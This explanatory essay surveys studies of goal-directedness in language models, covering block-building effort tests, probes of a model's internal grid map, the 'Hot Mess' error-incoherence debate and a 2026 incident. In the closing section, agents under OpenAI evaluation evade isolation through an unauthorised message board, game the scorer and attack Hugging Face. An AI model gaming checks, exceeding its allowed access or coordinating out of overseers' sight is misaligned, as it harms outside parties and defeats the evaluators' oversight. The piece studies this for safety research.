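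Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in spring 2025. Every model took significantly fewer height readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then continued without them, which made its towers worse.

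In other tasks, the models had to divide up to five blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while random actions and passages from Wikipedia interrupted them. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it had to work out which towers to build. Encouragement to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but scores stayed well below what the models' abilities allowed.

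The models ranked similarly across tasks, and their ranking roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model, at least in tasks involving blocks.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one that includes it. If the model also slacks off on the small task, the method will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. Developers may also have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that takes only one reading per block may be putting that goal ahead of the tower rather than slacking off. Everitt and colleagues measure only how far the model pursues the goal in the prompt.

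A high score would therefore be evidence about assigned goals, but a low score isn't evidence that a model has no goals. The scores are also out of date. The experiment left out models trained to reason at length, because they often invented the results of their own actions, and newer systems can work on difficult tasks for hours.

### Finding a map inside the model

A model may also fail because it has misunderstood its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for such mistakes inside OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a model small enough to study closely. The model was given a grid as text and had to reach a goal square, choosing one step at a time. All its steps were optimal on grids without obstacles, but only 67% were on the most maze-like grids.

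The researchers then reflected and rotated the grids, and swapped the starting square with the goal. These changes don't make a grid harder, and they made no significant difference to the model's performance. A model that mostly relied on a habit, such as going right, would have done worse on some versions. The result is therefore good evidence that the goal's position guided the model's steps.

Some grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and then reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken steps went towards the key. The researchers suggest that it may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues saw a stronger version of this behaviour in their key-collecting agent, but this model's prompt stated the goal and explained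 what keys were for.

To see what information the model had encoded, the researchers trained probes to predict each square's contents from its internal activity. The best probes were right about 70% of the time. On average, they located the model and the goal to within two squares, but they often missed walls. Reading a network's activity therefore seems more promising than reading its weights, which Rajcic and Søgaard tried.

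The probes add to the behavioural evidence because they let us judge a step by the map the model seems to have had. If the model believes the goal is on its left, a step to the left is a sensible attempt to reach it, even if the goal is really on the right. On average, 58% of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the map decoded by the probes. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

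That conclusion is plausible but not secure. The model has only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some of its mistakes would match even an irrelevant map by luck. Across all steps, the decoded map also predicted the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did (83% against 87%). The researchers think this is because they reduced imprecise information about where things are to a single position. If they allow several possible positions for the model and the goal, the decoded maps fit its behaviour better than the real grid does, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

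Other probes tested whether the model's plans could be decoded. After the model had reasoned about the grid, a probe could identify its next step 66% of the time, compared with 42% before it reasoned and 25% for guessing. A probe could recover all of the next five steps in only about 7% of cases. That is far better than the roughly 0.1% expected from guessing, but it is weak evidence of a detailed plan.

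A probe can also read information that the model never uses. To test for this, the researchers replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of move only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the places where the probes had found the map, did not change the move. So the study shows that the model represents roughly where its goal is, but it does not yet show that this particular representation directs the model's moves. The goal also came from the prompt, so the probe results are not evidence about any goal the model might bring to a task by itself.

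### The same mistake or a different one each time

If a system consistently pursued the wrong goal, we might expect it to fail in the same way again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, investigate whether language models do. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. If an archer's arrows land around a point 3 cm to the left of the target, with a variance of 1, her average squared error is 3² + 1 = 10 and her error-incoherence is 10%. If another archer's arrows land around a point only 1 cm to the left, but with a variance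 of 9, his average squared error is also 1² + 9 = 10, but his error-incoherence is 90%.

One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones still varied more, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to a question about being disconnected, which we would hardly expect from a system with a firm view about its own survival.

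This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have consistent preferences. They combined many answers before fitting utilities, and a model's average answers can form a stable ranking even if its individual answers vary a lot.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell faster. Hägele and colleagues infer that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

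They conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The exception is when developers train a system on the wrong objective. They worry that bias would then come to dominate, because a more capable system would follow its training more faithfully.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique published soon afterwards, objects that error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost completely incoherent, even though it hardly ever goes wrong. The measure also rates a broken model as perfectly coherent if it gives the same answer to everything. The critic also points out that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments, and that the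 small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, which has little to do with having the wrong goal.

The critic adds that the paper largely leaves out systems that hide their goals. Such a system might do its best in every test, so we could learn the limits of its ability from its errors, but nothing about its aims. A system that doesn't care about the test poses a similar problem. A student who ticks boxes at random to leave an exam early is pursuing a goal, even though nearly all her error comes from variance.

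Other critics criticize the experiments themselves. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation that has nothing to do with the models. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about long reasoning but argues that the single number combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

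In a reply, the research team accepted part of the criticism. They conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because the study measured only whether errors are consistent across attempts, not how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within one attempt are related. They also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply about superintelligent systems. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence" but still predicts that consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal is less likely.

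I think the finding about long reasoning is useful, but it concerns how reliably a model carries out an assigned task. A wrong goal about the world would give a model no particular reason to choose one wrong answer over another in a science quiz. A commenter discussing the critique, who considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, was willing to accept that capable systems can be less well coordinated than simple ones. Google, for example, is probably less coherent than when it had ten employees, but it can do far more. So even if more capable AI is less coherent, it might still be very good at achieving its goals.

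### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of these experiments gave models small tasks. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, many of them worked together to attack a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher investigated the attack in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

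According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat in the evaluation within four hours. They then spent several days working together on ways to make the scorer accept their cheating. METR concluded that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

This is strong evidence that the agents were goal-directed during the evaluation. Asking what would best get them a high score makes sense of several days of varied behaviour, including responses to obstacles that they were very unlikely to have met in exactly that form before. The incident also suggests that the models' tendency to put in less than full effort in Everitt and colleagues' block-building tasks is a poor guide to how hard newer agents will work.

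The agents' persistence is much weaker evidence of a lasting goal, because three kinds of agent would have kept trying for as long as the evaluation continued: one that wanted only a high score in this evaluation, one that had learned in training never to give up on a task, and one that wanted power later and saw a high score as a step towards it. We would learn more from what the agents did once the score was settled. An agent that cared only about the score would have no further use for its access to another company's computers, while one with a lasting goal might try to keep it.

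The focus on the scorer is some evidence for a goal limited to the evaluation. An agent that wanted power for later would probably have put some effort into things useful afterwards, unless it was hiding its intentions or hadn't yet had the chance. The focus also fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning made a model more responsive to what it believed a grader would reward.

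The agents didn't all behave alike. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, an online discussion of the report, describes one agent that worked out what another was doing to Hugging Face, called it malicious and decided to take no part. If the agents were copies of a single model, whether a copy joined the attack must have depended partly on chance or on what it had read. This counts against the idea that every copy had the same fixed goal and would pursue it whatever the circumstances.

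Still, a goal doesn't have to last long to do harm. Carlsmith's coding agent had only ten minutes, but these agents had days, which was long enough for them to attack an outside company for the sake of a test score. A permanent loss of human control would require goals with a longer horizon, though a single assigned task that lasted for months might provide one.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and some readers criticised the restrictions on their access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to try to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Such inquiries could take weeks or months.
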